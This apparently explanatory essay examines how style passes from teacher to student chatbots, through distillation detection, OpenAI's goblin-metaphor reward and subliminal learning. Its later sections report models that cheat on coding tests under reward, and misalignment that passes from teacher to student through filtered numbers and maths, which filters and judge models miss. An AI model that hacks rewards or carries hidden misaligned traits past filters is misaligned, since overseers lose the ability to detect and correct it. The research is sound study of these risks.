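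The experiments are good evidence that students inherit their teachers' style. The two Qwen students began with identical parameters and trained on answers to the same prompts, so the teachers' answers were the only planned difference between them. Training used no raters or reward models, which rules out the usual source of convergence. In the first experiment, the students' styles started far apart and converged because they trained on the same teacher's text. In both experiments, the style of the fine-tuning data largely overrode what the students had learned in pretraining.

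The second experiment tested whether the students differed from each other, but not whether the student trained on Llama's answers would pass for Llama. It also didn't compare two students trained on the same answers. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites work showing that classifiers can distinguish models that differ only in their random starting values or in the order of their training examples, and *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) also reports such "natural fingerprints" in models trained on identical data. Such chance differences could account for some of the 98.9%, but probably not much, because Llama and Gemma differed in far more than these factors and were still hard to tell apart after training on the same dialogues.

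### Repeating the tests on newer models

In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran the classifier on five model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama). They trained it on an old version from each family, and it identified new texts from those versions 99.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 72.0% on three later versions from each family, and to 65.3% when the subject matter and instructions also changed. A family evidently keeps part of its style from one version to the next, perhaps because developers reuse their own models' outputs, as OpenAI did with its goblins. But a classifier goes out of date almost as quickly as a list of marker words.

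Ko and colleagues did not repeat the two training experiments, but they ran the check that the Qwen experiment lacked. They took one open model, gave it a small set of extra parameters for each of three candidate teachers (GPT, Claude and Gemini), and trained each set to predict that teacher's text. The basic score of a text for teacher k is

score = average over words of [log pₖ(word) − log p₀(word)]

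where pₖ is the probability the model gives the word with teacher k's extra parameters and p₀ is the probability without them. A high score means that knowing how teacher k writes makes the text easier to predict. The team put the three scores on a common scale, using texts from Mistral and Llama as a reference, and assigned each text to the teacher with the highest.

The researchers tested the method on six public models whose makers had named the teacher, two for each candidate. It attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to the real teacher. It identified GPT as the teacher of both GPT students, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. None of the extra parameters helped on 68% of texts from Falcon3 and 75% from Granite 3.0, two models with no reported distillation from the three candidate families. For the six students, that share ranged from 0.6% to 30.2%.

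Other researchers use the probabilities the student assigns to text, which outsiders can compute when a developer publishes the model. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) measures how strongly the student prefers each candidate teacher's text compared with a reference model. This method almost always identifies the teacher when the student had only one and fine-tuning on that teacher's answers was the last stage of training. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained small Llama models with and without a Qwen teacher's reasoning and used them to calibrate a test for a suspect model. In this small trial, the test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 2%. Commercial developers seldom train models this simply. They may mix several teachers, and they usually follow fine-tuning with preference training.

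### What students copy

Feuer and Hegde studied formatting, which is easy to count. They had more than 50 open models answer prompts from WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They then fine-tuned one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on answers from Qwen 2.5 72B and another on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how many times each formatting feature appeared in the two teachers' and their students' answers to 80 test questions.

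| Feature | Qwen teacher | Its student | Llama teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold passages | 741 | 808 | 406 | 331 |
| Bulleted lists | 230 | 260 | 116 | 109 |
| Second-level headings | 0 | 0 | 38 | 13 |
| Third-level headings | 135 | 149 | 22 | 32 |

Averaged over ten features, the Qwen student used each one 1.05 times as often as its teacher, and the Llama student 0.90 times as often. (The paper's text gives similar numbers but attaches them to the wrong models.) On average, the Qwen student used the features 2.61 times as often as the Llama student. This exaggerates the gap because it includes a rare kind of heading that occurred 33 times in one student's answers and 3 times in the other's. Without that heading, the average is about 1.7. The four models' answers were nearly equal in length, so longer answers don't explain why the Qwen student used more bold text.

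The teachers' abilities did not transfer in the same way. On six benchmarks, the student of the stronger teacher beat the other student only half the time, as chance would predict. Six comparisons are too few to show that skill never transfers, but the students' written answers also suggest that it transferred less well than style. A judge model preferred the Qwen student's answers more often than the Llama student's. On five of the 80 questions, the ranking reversed when the Llama teacher replaced its student, and in four of those the judge had marked the student down for factual errors, although it had its teacher's layout. Feuer and Hegde conclude that tone, clarity and comprehensiveness transfer readily in fine-tuning, while mathematics and knowledge of the world transfer only when developers select the data for that purpose. A student that sounds like a stronger model may therefore be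 much less capable.

#### Several teachers at once

Drawing on several teachers ought to dilute the habits of each. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested a version of this idea with about 15,000 questions that already had human-written answers. They had Llama 3.1 answer all of them for one dataset and shared them among four models from different developers for another. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on each dataset and on the human answers. To see how narrow the results had become, they measured how predictable the new models' answers were to the original Llama, using perplexity:

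perplexity = e^(average loss per word)

where the loss is the same quantity that pretraining reduces. A low value means that the original model finds the text unsurprising.

The original 8-billion-parameter Llama had a perplexity of 1.30 on its own answers, compared with 1.26 after training on Llama's answers alone, 1.38 after training on the mixture, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Models trained on the mixture were better at predicting human-written answers than models trained on Llama's alone. Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that using several sources can reduce the narrowing that synthetic data causes.

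This conclusion is weakened because the single teacher and the student were always Llama models, and text from Llama is bound to be predictable to a Llama model. A comparison with a single teacher from another family, such as Qwen, would have separated the effect of using several teachers from the effect of using unfamiliar ones. Feuer and Hegde also blended teachers and found no benefit, but they measured benchmark scores, so the two results are compatible.

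Neither study counted how often particular tics appeared. If a student's rate of using a phrase is roughly the average of its teachers' rates, a phrase that one of four teachers uses eight times per 10,000 words, and the others never use, would appear about twice per 10,000 words in the student's output, while a phrase that all four use eight times would stay at eight. Mixing teachers would then make a student harder to trace to any one of them but would not reduce the habits that chatbots share. It might also do little to reduce traits that students acquire without any visible sign of them in the training text.

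### Models that name another company as their maker

Some chatbots give the wrong answer when users ask who made them. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collects several reports of this. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to an OpenAI page for developers. Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, replied that it was Wenxin, a model from the Chinese search company Baidu. ByteDance's Seed identified itself as ChatGPT.

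The researchers then asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, often in a language other than the developer's own. Seven models (26%) described themselves incorrectly, most often by naming the wrong creator. Spark now answered every question correctly.

Li and colleagues attribute the models' confusion about their identity to hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently, and reject the idea that these developers had reused other companies' models. They counted parts of speech in each model's answers and found that versions of the same model had similar counts, while the confused models' counts differed clearly from those of other models. This is reasonable evidence that the companies had not simply put their own names on ChatGPT. It does little to rule out training on ChatGPT's answers, because a model trained that way is still a separate model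 and may differ from ChatGPT in many ways. The measure was also unstable, since pairs of models that looked alike on one set of questions could differ considerably on another. The study also assumed from the start that developers were acting in good faith.

Hallucination also doesn't explain why a model gives a particular wrong name for its maker. The most likely source of the name is text in which a chatbot introduces itself. iFlytek said that its training data had included widely used datasets with links to OpenAI. Web pages that quote ChatGPT could be enough to cause the mistake, and so could a set of distilled answers that nobody had cleaned. The wrong name is therefore good evidence that a model trained on text by or about another chatbot, but it is little evidence of how that text got into the training data.

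A correct answer is even less informative, because developers can teach a model its own name with a few fine-tuning examples. Spark's quick recovery suggests that this is easy. None of the four models that Li and colleagues classed as fine-tuned versions of an existing model made the mistake. Companies have a reason to fix this mistake first, so its absence is almost no evidence about the other habits a model may have inherited.

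### From style back to ancestry

Outsiders usually want to identify a model's undisclosed teacher from its prose. Sun and colleagues tried this with their five chat models and Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic data. They left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and had it assign each of the omitted model's answers to one of those five. It labelled 82.8% of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's.

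Grok may well have learned from ChatGPT. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, cite court testimony by Elon Musk that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Their classifier tended to label Grok's answers as ChatGPT's, but it did the same with answers from Claude and Gemini, so the label is weak evidence about Grok in particular. The classifier also had no "none of these" option, and it could not show which model had learned from which. For example, it assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. Only the release dates show which of the two could have learned from the other, since Microsoft released Phi-4 months after GPT-4o.

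#### Slop forensics

Sam Paech, who maintains a public set of model tests called EQ-Bench, built a tool that uses lists of phrases instead of the classifier. SourcePulse's *slop-forensics* describes four stages. "Slop" means words and phrases that a model uses far too often. First, the user has each model write texts from a standard set of prompts. The tool then counts words and phrases, filters out common words and numbers, and scores how repetitive each model is. Next, it lists the overused expressions, and these lists can also help to suppress them, as Antislop does. Finally, it groups models by the similarity of their profiles and draws a family tree, using software that biologists wrote to reconstruct the descent of species.

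In May 2025 Paech applied the method to DeepSeek's updated R1. The model's profile had moved away from OpenAI's models and towards Google's Gemini family, and he inferred that DeepSeek had probably switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's for its synthetic data. DeepSeek's denial to the referees of its R1 paper was about OpenAI's reasoning examples, so it does not cover Gemini.

A shift between two versions from the same developer is better evidence of training on another model's outputs than a single resemblance, though new raters or more Gemini text in a fresh web crawl could also have caused it. The tree is hard to interpret because a chatbot can be trained on the outputs of several models, whereas species mostly descend from a single parent line. The software also draws a tree for any set of profiles, whether or not they are related. The profiles are growing more alike, too. For example,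 "Elara", a name for fantasy heroines that was once specific to certain models, now appears in stories by many.

#### Tests on recent models

Nobody has published a check of Paech's inference against DeepSeek's training records, but two larger studies have since applied other methods to newer models. Ko and colleagues tested seven recent releases from Chinese developers. Their method attributed 93.8% of texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, 85.2% from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 84.7% from Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to Claude. It attributed 90.6% of texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT, although Gemini was one of the options. If both this result and Paech's are right, DeepSeek's style changed again within about a year.

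These shares are as high as those for models with known teachers, but the method had only three model families to choose from. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five leading models to name the source of each text without a list of candidates. The three best, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight developers. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 77% of the texts by Kimi K2.6 to Moonshot. The method of Ko and colleagues, which did not include Moonshot as an option, attributed Kimi K2.6 to Claude.

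The next release, Kimi K3, gave a different result. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of its texts to Claude, and did the same with GLM-5.3. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. Desai and colleagues consider these results consistent with public accusations of distillation, including Anthropic's against Moonshot and Zhipu.

They also test a more innocent explanation, that a model asked about an unfamiliar style names a developer it knows. They think this explains most of the open-model texts that the detectors attributed to Claude, because the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive traits. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors noted the dry wit they had found in Claude's texts. Opus 5.5 also noted endings that return to the opening, and Argon noted dashes with spaces around them. The detectors found these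 traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shifts, even after the team removed the dense manner that recent models share. Two of the detectors are Anthropic models, but Google's model agreed with them, which makes it less likely that they simply favoured Claude.

The evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on another model's outputs is therefore stronger than a single classifier could provide, but it still rests on resemblance. The most useful control would be a large 2026 model whose developer could show that it had used no rival's outputs. The two control models in the study by Ko and colleagues are small and older, so they may lack a style that has since become common to all large chatbots. Without a modern control, nobody knows how often an independently trained model would be mistaken for Claude or GPT. *Reference-Based Distillation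 Detection in LLMs* describes the ancestry of current models as already deeply entangled, which would make such a control hard to find.

Correctly identifying the teacher model would not show how its outputs reached the later model. UltraChat and WildChat are both public datasets full of ChatGPT's answers, so a developer could give a model ChatGPT's style without sending a question to OpenAI. The answers could also come from web pages or fraudulent accounts. Nolan (2025), reporting for *Fortune* on OpenAI's suspicions about DeepSeek, noted that OpenAI could have difficulty proving exactly what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

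## The spread of goblin metaphors across OpenAI's models

When OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, the company could search its own training data and reward signals for the cause, whereas outsiders have to guess from a model's prose which earlier models influenced it. OpenAI published its findings on 29 April 2026.

OpenAI staff first measured the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time. The company did not publish the earlier rates, so it is unclear how common the words were before or after the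 launch.

GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise in March 2026, though OpenAI gave no percentage. Some users complained online that the word was appearing in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*. This time the company found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That setting used a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In it, OpenAI instructed the model to be a nerdy, playful and wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

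Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response, compared with that of all other responses, was therefore

(0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Responses from the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. Training explains only part of that ratio. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk about fantasy games more than other people do. The ratio also counts a response five times if it mentions goblins five times.

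### The reward behind the word

OpenAI suspected that training for its personality settings was amplifying its models' use of goblin metaphors. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a task and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With help from Codex, its coding agent, the company compared answers from this training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

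If creatures had no effect on the signal's scores, it would favour them in about half of the datasets. A figure of 76.2% is harder to explain by chance the more datasets there were, but OpenAI reported neither their number nor the size of the score differences. Sixteen datasets out of 21 would produce that percentage, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about once in 75 audits. That would be modest evidence, since staff picked this signal out from among others. With a hundred datasets, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

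The audit also can't show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself or playful answers that happened to contain it. Zamaraeva and colleagues addressed this problem for "rather than" by deleting the clause and scoring the sentence again, and the same test would work for goblins. The distinction makes little difference to the model's later behaviour, because either kind of reward makes answers with goblins more likely.

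### How the habit left the Nerdy prompt

The reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in other answers. OpenAI's explanation combines two mechanisms that could have caused this. Within one training run, a habit rewarded under one prompt can generalise to answers written without it. The company can then pass the habit to its next model by using the earlier model's answers as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples.

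For generalisation within a run, OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared as training went on, both with the Nerdy prompt and without it. The two rates grew by nearly the same relative proportion. For example, if goblins rose from 1% to 5% of answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.05% without it. The ratio between the rates stays at a hundred throughout, so a habit can spread to every user and still look like a peculiarity of one setting. Equal relative growth is what one would expect if training raised the model's inclination towards the word by a fixed amount δ, whatever the prompt:

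log p_after(goblin | prompt) = log p_before(goblin | prompt) + δ

OpenAI does not propose this formula, but it fits the pattern that the company describes.

This is the best evidence in the account because the two rates come from the same model at the same points in training. It is not proof, because another reward signal could have favoured creatures in ordinary answers. A second run without the Nerdy reward would settle the question, but OpenAI reported no such run.

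The evidence for reuse is weaker and consists only of the creature words that staff found in GPT-5.5's SFT data. Staff also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI did not say how many examples contained such words, how many of those examples an earlier model had written, or how many creature words a normal set of examples would contain.

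### Why GPT-5.5 had more goblins without Nerdy

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI says GPT-5.5's training began before anyone had found the cause.

The earlier percentages imply that GPT-5.4's goblin rate without the Nerdy setting was about 0.34 of its overall average, so retiring the setting should have removed about two-thirds of the mentions. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.5 exceeded the level before that drop or only the level after it. If it exceeded the level before the drop, GPT-5.5 must have mentioned goblins at least about 2.9 times (1 / 0.34) as often as GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy.

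Reused answers could produce a rise of that size if some of them came from the Nerdy setting. Suppose that a model trained on examples uses a word about as often as the examples do, and that a share x of the examples are Nerdy answers whose system prompt the developer has dropped. Relative to ordinary answers, the new rate is

(1 − x) × 1 + x × 78

With x at 3%, this comes to 3.3. If the developer reuses only ordinary answers, the rate stays the same, so copying alone does not make a habit grow. A habit grows only if training rewards it or uses examples from a source in which it is already stronger, and both may have happened with GPT-5.5.

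### A laboratory version

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since put two small open models through something close to the goblin loop in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-4B answer 10,000 user prompts under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, plus an instruction to always mention goblins. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the answers that mentioned goblins. Each training run used the same system prompt for all its examples, and the researchers then counted goblin mentions under that prompt and under others.

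The prompt attached to the examples made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three system prompts.

| Training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| No system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| No system prompt, then the specific prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

When training examples included a specific system prompt, the model learned a habit that was largely confined to that prompt. With the Nerdy sentence alone as the prompt, the gap between that prompt and the others was 61.9 percentage points. When the examples had no system prompt, the habit appeared under every prompt. After such training, habits the model later learned under a specific prompt also appeared under others. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under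 every prompt. On this account, training that changes the default persona changes behaviour everywhere, while training in a role far from it mostly changes behaviour in that role.

Before any fine-tuning, researchers measured how far each of 15 prompts moved the model's internal activations from their default state. Across four habits, including mentioning goblins and flattery, habits trained under prompts that moved the activations further spread less to other prompts (an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). The researchers also tried adding a penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt. Without the penalty, Qwen learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and also mentioned them in 39.4% of its answers under other prompts. With the penalty, that fell to 4.5%, and Qwen still mentioned goblins under the training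 prompt.

These results support the reuse mechanism but raise a question about the other one. OpenAI has not said whether its SFT examples kept the Nerdy prompt. If it removed the prompt, the goblin metaphors should have spread widely, based on the laboratory result. If it kept the prompt, they should mostly have stayed in the Nerdy setting, unless earlier training had already spread them beyond it. The confinement seen with the Nerdy sentence also fits poorly with OpenAI's report that a reward given only under the Nerdy prompt increased goblin metaphors outside it.

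Differences in method may explain the conflict. Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit with supervised fine-tuning, using a goblin in every example, whereas OpenAI rewarded it during reinforcement learning, in a model with a long training history. In Zhao and colleagues' one reinforcement learning experiment, Qwen learned to cheat on coding problems under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. It cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and 53.6% under one that forbade cheating. Rewarded habits can evidently appear outside the prompt they were learned under, at least when that prompt is close to the model's usual role.

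A controlled test of OpenAI's account would need four training runs from the same starting model: one with the Nerdy reward, one with SFT examples that mention creatures, one with both, and one with neither. The runs without creature examples should get other answers to the same prompts, to keep the amount of training equal. Researchers would then count creatures in answers to a large set of ordinary questions, and repeat each run with different random starting values because creature words are so rare. A developer could run this test on a small model at modest cost.

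### Fixes and later models

Besides retiring Nerdy, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Neither step could help GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex, where employees had noticed the habit at once. The instruction tells the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* quotes it next to a ban on another tic, sentences like "I will do X, not Y". OpenAI also published a command that removes the creature instruction, for users who like the goblins.

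The instruction leaked before OpenAI explained it, and people tried to get the models to mention goblins. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an hour of mostly failed attempts with five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. With no system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G. It also never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The poster took this as evidence against a training artefact and leaned towards explaining the goblins as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

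The failed attempts are weak evidence against OpenAI's figures. The habit was to use goblins as passing metaphors for other things, which a question about creatures does not test. Ten tries are also too few, because if a tic appears in one answer in a hundred, ten answers will miss it 90% of the time. The same post cites evidence of the rise from the traffic of LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A commenter who had asked GPT-5.5 for wry humour got goblins in every other reply. Another commenter suggested that a tester had misunderstood "gremlin", an old engineers' word for an unexplained fault. That could explain some gremlins in coding work, but it hardly explains the pigeons or the concentration in one personality.

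Nobody appears to have published creature counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), and GPT-6 reached all ChatGPT users in October. The complaints reported since August are about other habits. That month, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described users whose chatbot had begun to swear unprompted, for unknown reasons. In October, OpenAI adjusted GPT-6 to make it less flattering, according to Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT*.

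OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time, so even a sharp fall in goblin metaphors would not show which mechanism had mattered. A small remaining excess would also be ambiguous, because web pages from after April 2026 contain many articles and jokes about ChatGPT's goblins. A model can pick up a trait from descriptions of it, as the model that learned about Pangolin's German did.

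### An arbitrary word from a persona reward

The evidence for this case comes from OpenAI's analysis of its own product, and the company released no data and did no comparison run. The case is still informative because "goblin" is a rare and arbitrary word, so raters' shared taste is unlikely to be its source. OpenAI could also connect the word to a particular reward and find it again in a later model's training examples, which outsiders cannot do by comparing finished models.

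The reward was meant to train a playful, nerdy mentor personality for users who chose it, but some of its vocabulary also reached users who had not. OpenAI counted only mentions of creatures, so it is unknown whether ordinary answers also became more playful or more likely to undercut pretension. Such changes would be much harder to notice than goblin metaphors. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model took on a trait from another model that only scored its answers.

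## Whether inherited style reveals inherited values

OpenAI found creature words in GPT-5.5's training examples but did not report whether the Nerdy mentor's attitudes had come with them. The proxy claim would infer the answer from the shared style. That inference needs evidence that a shared habit of style shows one model trained on another's text, and separate evidence that such training also passes on values or persona.

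### How much a shared tic proves

Bayes' theorem gives the chance of inheritance once an observer has found the same tic in two models. Let I stand for inheritance, meaning that the later model trained on the earlier one's text:

P(I | match) = P(match | I) · P(I) / [P(match | I) · P(I) + P(match | no I) · (1 − P(I))]

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the observer puts the chance of inheritance at 0.3 before reading any of the prose, and thinks a student would pick up its teacher's tic nine times in ten. That is plausible for heavy fine-tuning, given how closely the students in Sun and colleagues' experiments followed their teachers. If the tic is a common one, such as "not X but Y", half of all models might have it anyway:

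(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44

If only 2% of models would develop the tic independently, the result is very different:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.284 ≈ 0.95

The difference between the two tics comes almost entirely from the coincidence rate. If students picked up tics only 45% of the time, the rare tic would still raise the observer's estimate to 0.91, but the common one would lower it slightly, to 0.28. Rare, arbitrary tics such as goblin metaphors are therefore informative, but an observer learns very little from flattery, bold headings and contrast constructions.

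A rare tic can also stop being useful evidence once many models share it, as with the name "Elara", or once jokes about it spread online, as happened with the goblins.

Searching for matches also turns up coincidences. An analyst who checks 500 rare expressions, each with a 2% chance of a coincidental match, should expect about ten matches between two unrelated models. Several common tics together are weaker evidence than they seem. If two of them were independent, the second would raise the probability from 0.44 to 0.58, but they usually occur together, since the same raters' taste can produce both "nuanced" and "underscore".

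The second step needs two more probabilities. Let v be the chance that the later model has some particular value of the earlier one if it trained on its text, and u the chance that it has that value if it did not:

P(value | match) = v · P(I | match) + u · (1 − P(I | match))

This assumes that the tic is evidence of the value only because it is evidence of inheritance. If a model has the value with probability v = 0.6 when it inherited the text and u = 0.1 when it did not, the observer's estimate that the model has the value is 0.25 before seeing any tic. A common tic raises the estimate to 0.32 and a rare one to 0.58. If v is only 0.15, even the rare tic raises the estimate only from 0.12 to 0.15, because the text seldom passes on the value even when the model almost certainly inherited the text.

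For some values, u is close to 1. Most chatbots refuse to help with a murder whoever trained them, so a shared tic adds almost no evidence about that value. Shared style could be a useful proxy only for unusual values, such as a political leaning or a readiness to deceive, and its usefulness depends on how far v exceeds u.

### Subliminal learning

The best-controlled evidence on this question comes from experiments in which the training text does not mention the trait. When a student model acquires its teacher's trait from such text, the effect is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) named and first described the effect, and *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, April 2026) gave a fuller account in *Nature*.

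The teacher model was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, with a system prompt telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. The researchers gave it short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them. They collected 30,000 continuations and deleted any that broke the format, which left only digits, spaces and basic punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these, without the owl prompt. They asked this student model for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 200 times each. It answered "owl" 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

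The same thing happened with the other animals and trees the researchers tried, ten in all. Students did not shift when they trained on numbers from a teacher that had no such prompt, or from one that was prompted to prefer a different animal, so the number format alone can't explain the effect. The effect was weaker when the researchers looked for the animal in the students' stories or multiple-choice answers.

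Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a trait closer to a value than a favourite animal is. Earlier work had shown that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security holes becomes hostile and deceptive on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in this way to make a teacher and had it continue lists of numbers. They also deleted every continuation containing any of 34 numbers with grim associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of harmless teachers and 0% for GPT-4.1 itself.

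Misalignment also passed to students through arithmetic. The misaligned teacher solved school mathematics problems and showed its reasoning. The researchers then discarded every wrong answer and every solution that a judge model rated as at all suspicious, which removed 56% of the data. Students trained on the remainder still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of those answers recommended murder.

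These rates are probably higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation. The researchers added an instruction to their test questions that made the questions resemble the training data, and found that this enlarged the effects.

Several results count against the possibility that the filters missed something. A model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. GPT-4.1 nano's preferences did not change when the researchers put the numbers in its prompt instead of training it on them, even when the prompt held the whole dataset. Most importantly, the trait usually failed to pass between different models. A coded reference to owls ought to have worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o alike, but only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other. An OpenAI developer has said in an interview that those two began from the same initial parameters.

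#### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters θ₀, and the teacher takes a small training step towards its trait:

θ_teacher = θ₀ + ε · Δ_T

Here Δ_T is the direction that most quickly lowers the teacher's loss, and ε is a small number. The loss might, for example, fall as the teacher names owls more often. On any input x, including a list of numbers, the teacher's outputs change by roughly ε · J(x) · Δ_T, where the matrix J(x) gives how much each output responds to each parameter.

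The student still has the parameters θ₀, so this small change is the only difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters in the direction

Δ_S ≈ 2ε · average over x of J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ_T

Multiplying this by the teacher's own direction gives

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ 2ε · average over x of |J(x) Δ_T|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's direction. Unless the average is exactly zero, a small enough step also lowers the student's loss on the teacher's original goal, so the student moves towards owls by imitating numbers. The same argument works for the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models.

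The argument no longer holds if the two models start from different parameters. Most of the student's error then comes from the difference between the two original models, so the student mostly learns to resemble the teacher as it was before it acquired its preference for owls. The rest of the error, which comes from that preference, has no fixed relation to the student's parameters.

The theorem covers one small step on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas the experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered text. The theorem also does not distinguish style from values. If a teacher's training step encouraged both mentions of goblins and a political opinion, a related student would move towards the combination. This supports the proxy claim, but only the combined loss is sure to fall, so one trait could weaken while the other grew.

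### How a preference can travel in numbers

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, worked out what the student learns. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour a particular way, as Lu and colleagues did with the assistant axis. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues measured how a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifted a teacher's average activations, and how fine-tuning on numbers the teacher generated shifted the student's. The two shifts became more closely aligned as training went on. A student trained on neutral numbers showed little such alignment.

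Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the later effect on the student, even though the system prompt was still there. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model reproduced the preference without any fine-tuning, and undoing that shift in the trained student removed more than half of the behaviour. The vector also predicted which traits would pass to students. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs had no effect on the model's answers, and students did not learn those preferences from numbers either.

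This suggests why the effect is usually confined to one model. Steering a model towards cats makes it talk about cats, and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in ways peculiar to that model. The filter removes the mentions of cats but not the changes in the numbers. Only a model whose internals link the same numbers to cats is affected by them. Consistent with this, steering the open model OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

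Blank and colleagues also steered teachers towards particular writing styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and concise styles. The more strongly a steering vector affected an untrained model, the better the style passed to the students. Style can therefore also pass by the hidden route, and a student might pick up a teacher's verbal tic that a search of its training text would not find.

Researchers disagree about the kind of training this requires. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with LoRA. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it in a small model while training all of its parameters. Outsiders can't say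 whether the GPT results depended on LoRA, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

### How reliable the effect is

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the original experiments used. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) therefore repeated the number experiment on models with public parameters. They tested actors and politicians as well as animals, and chess moves as well as numbers.

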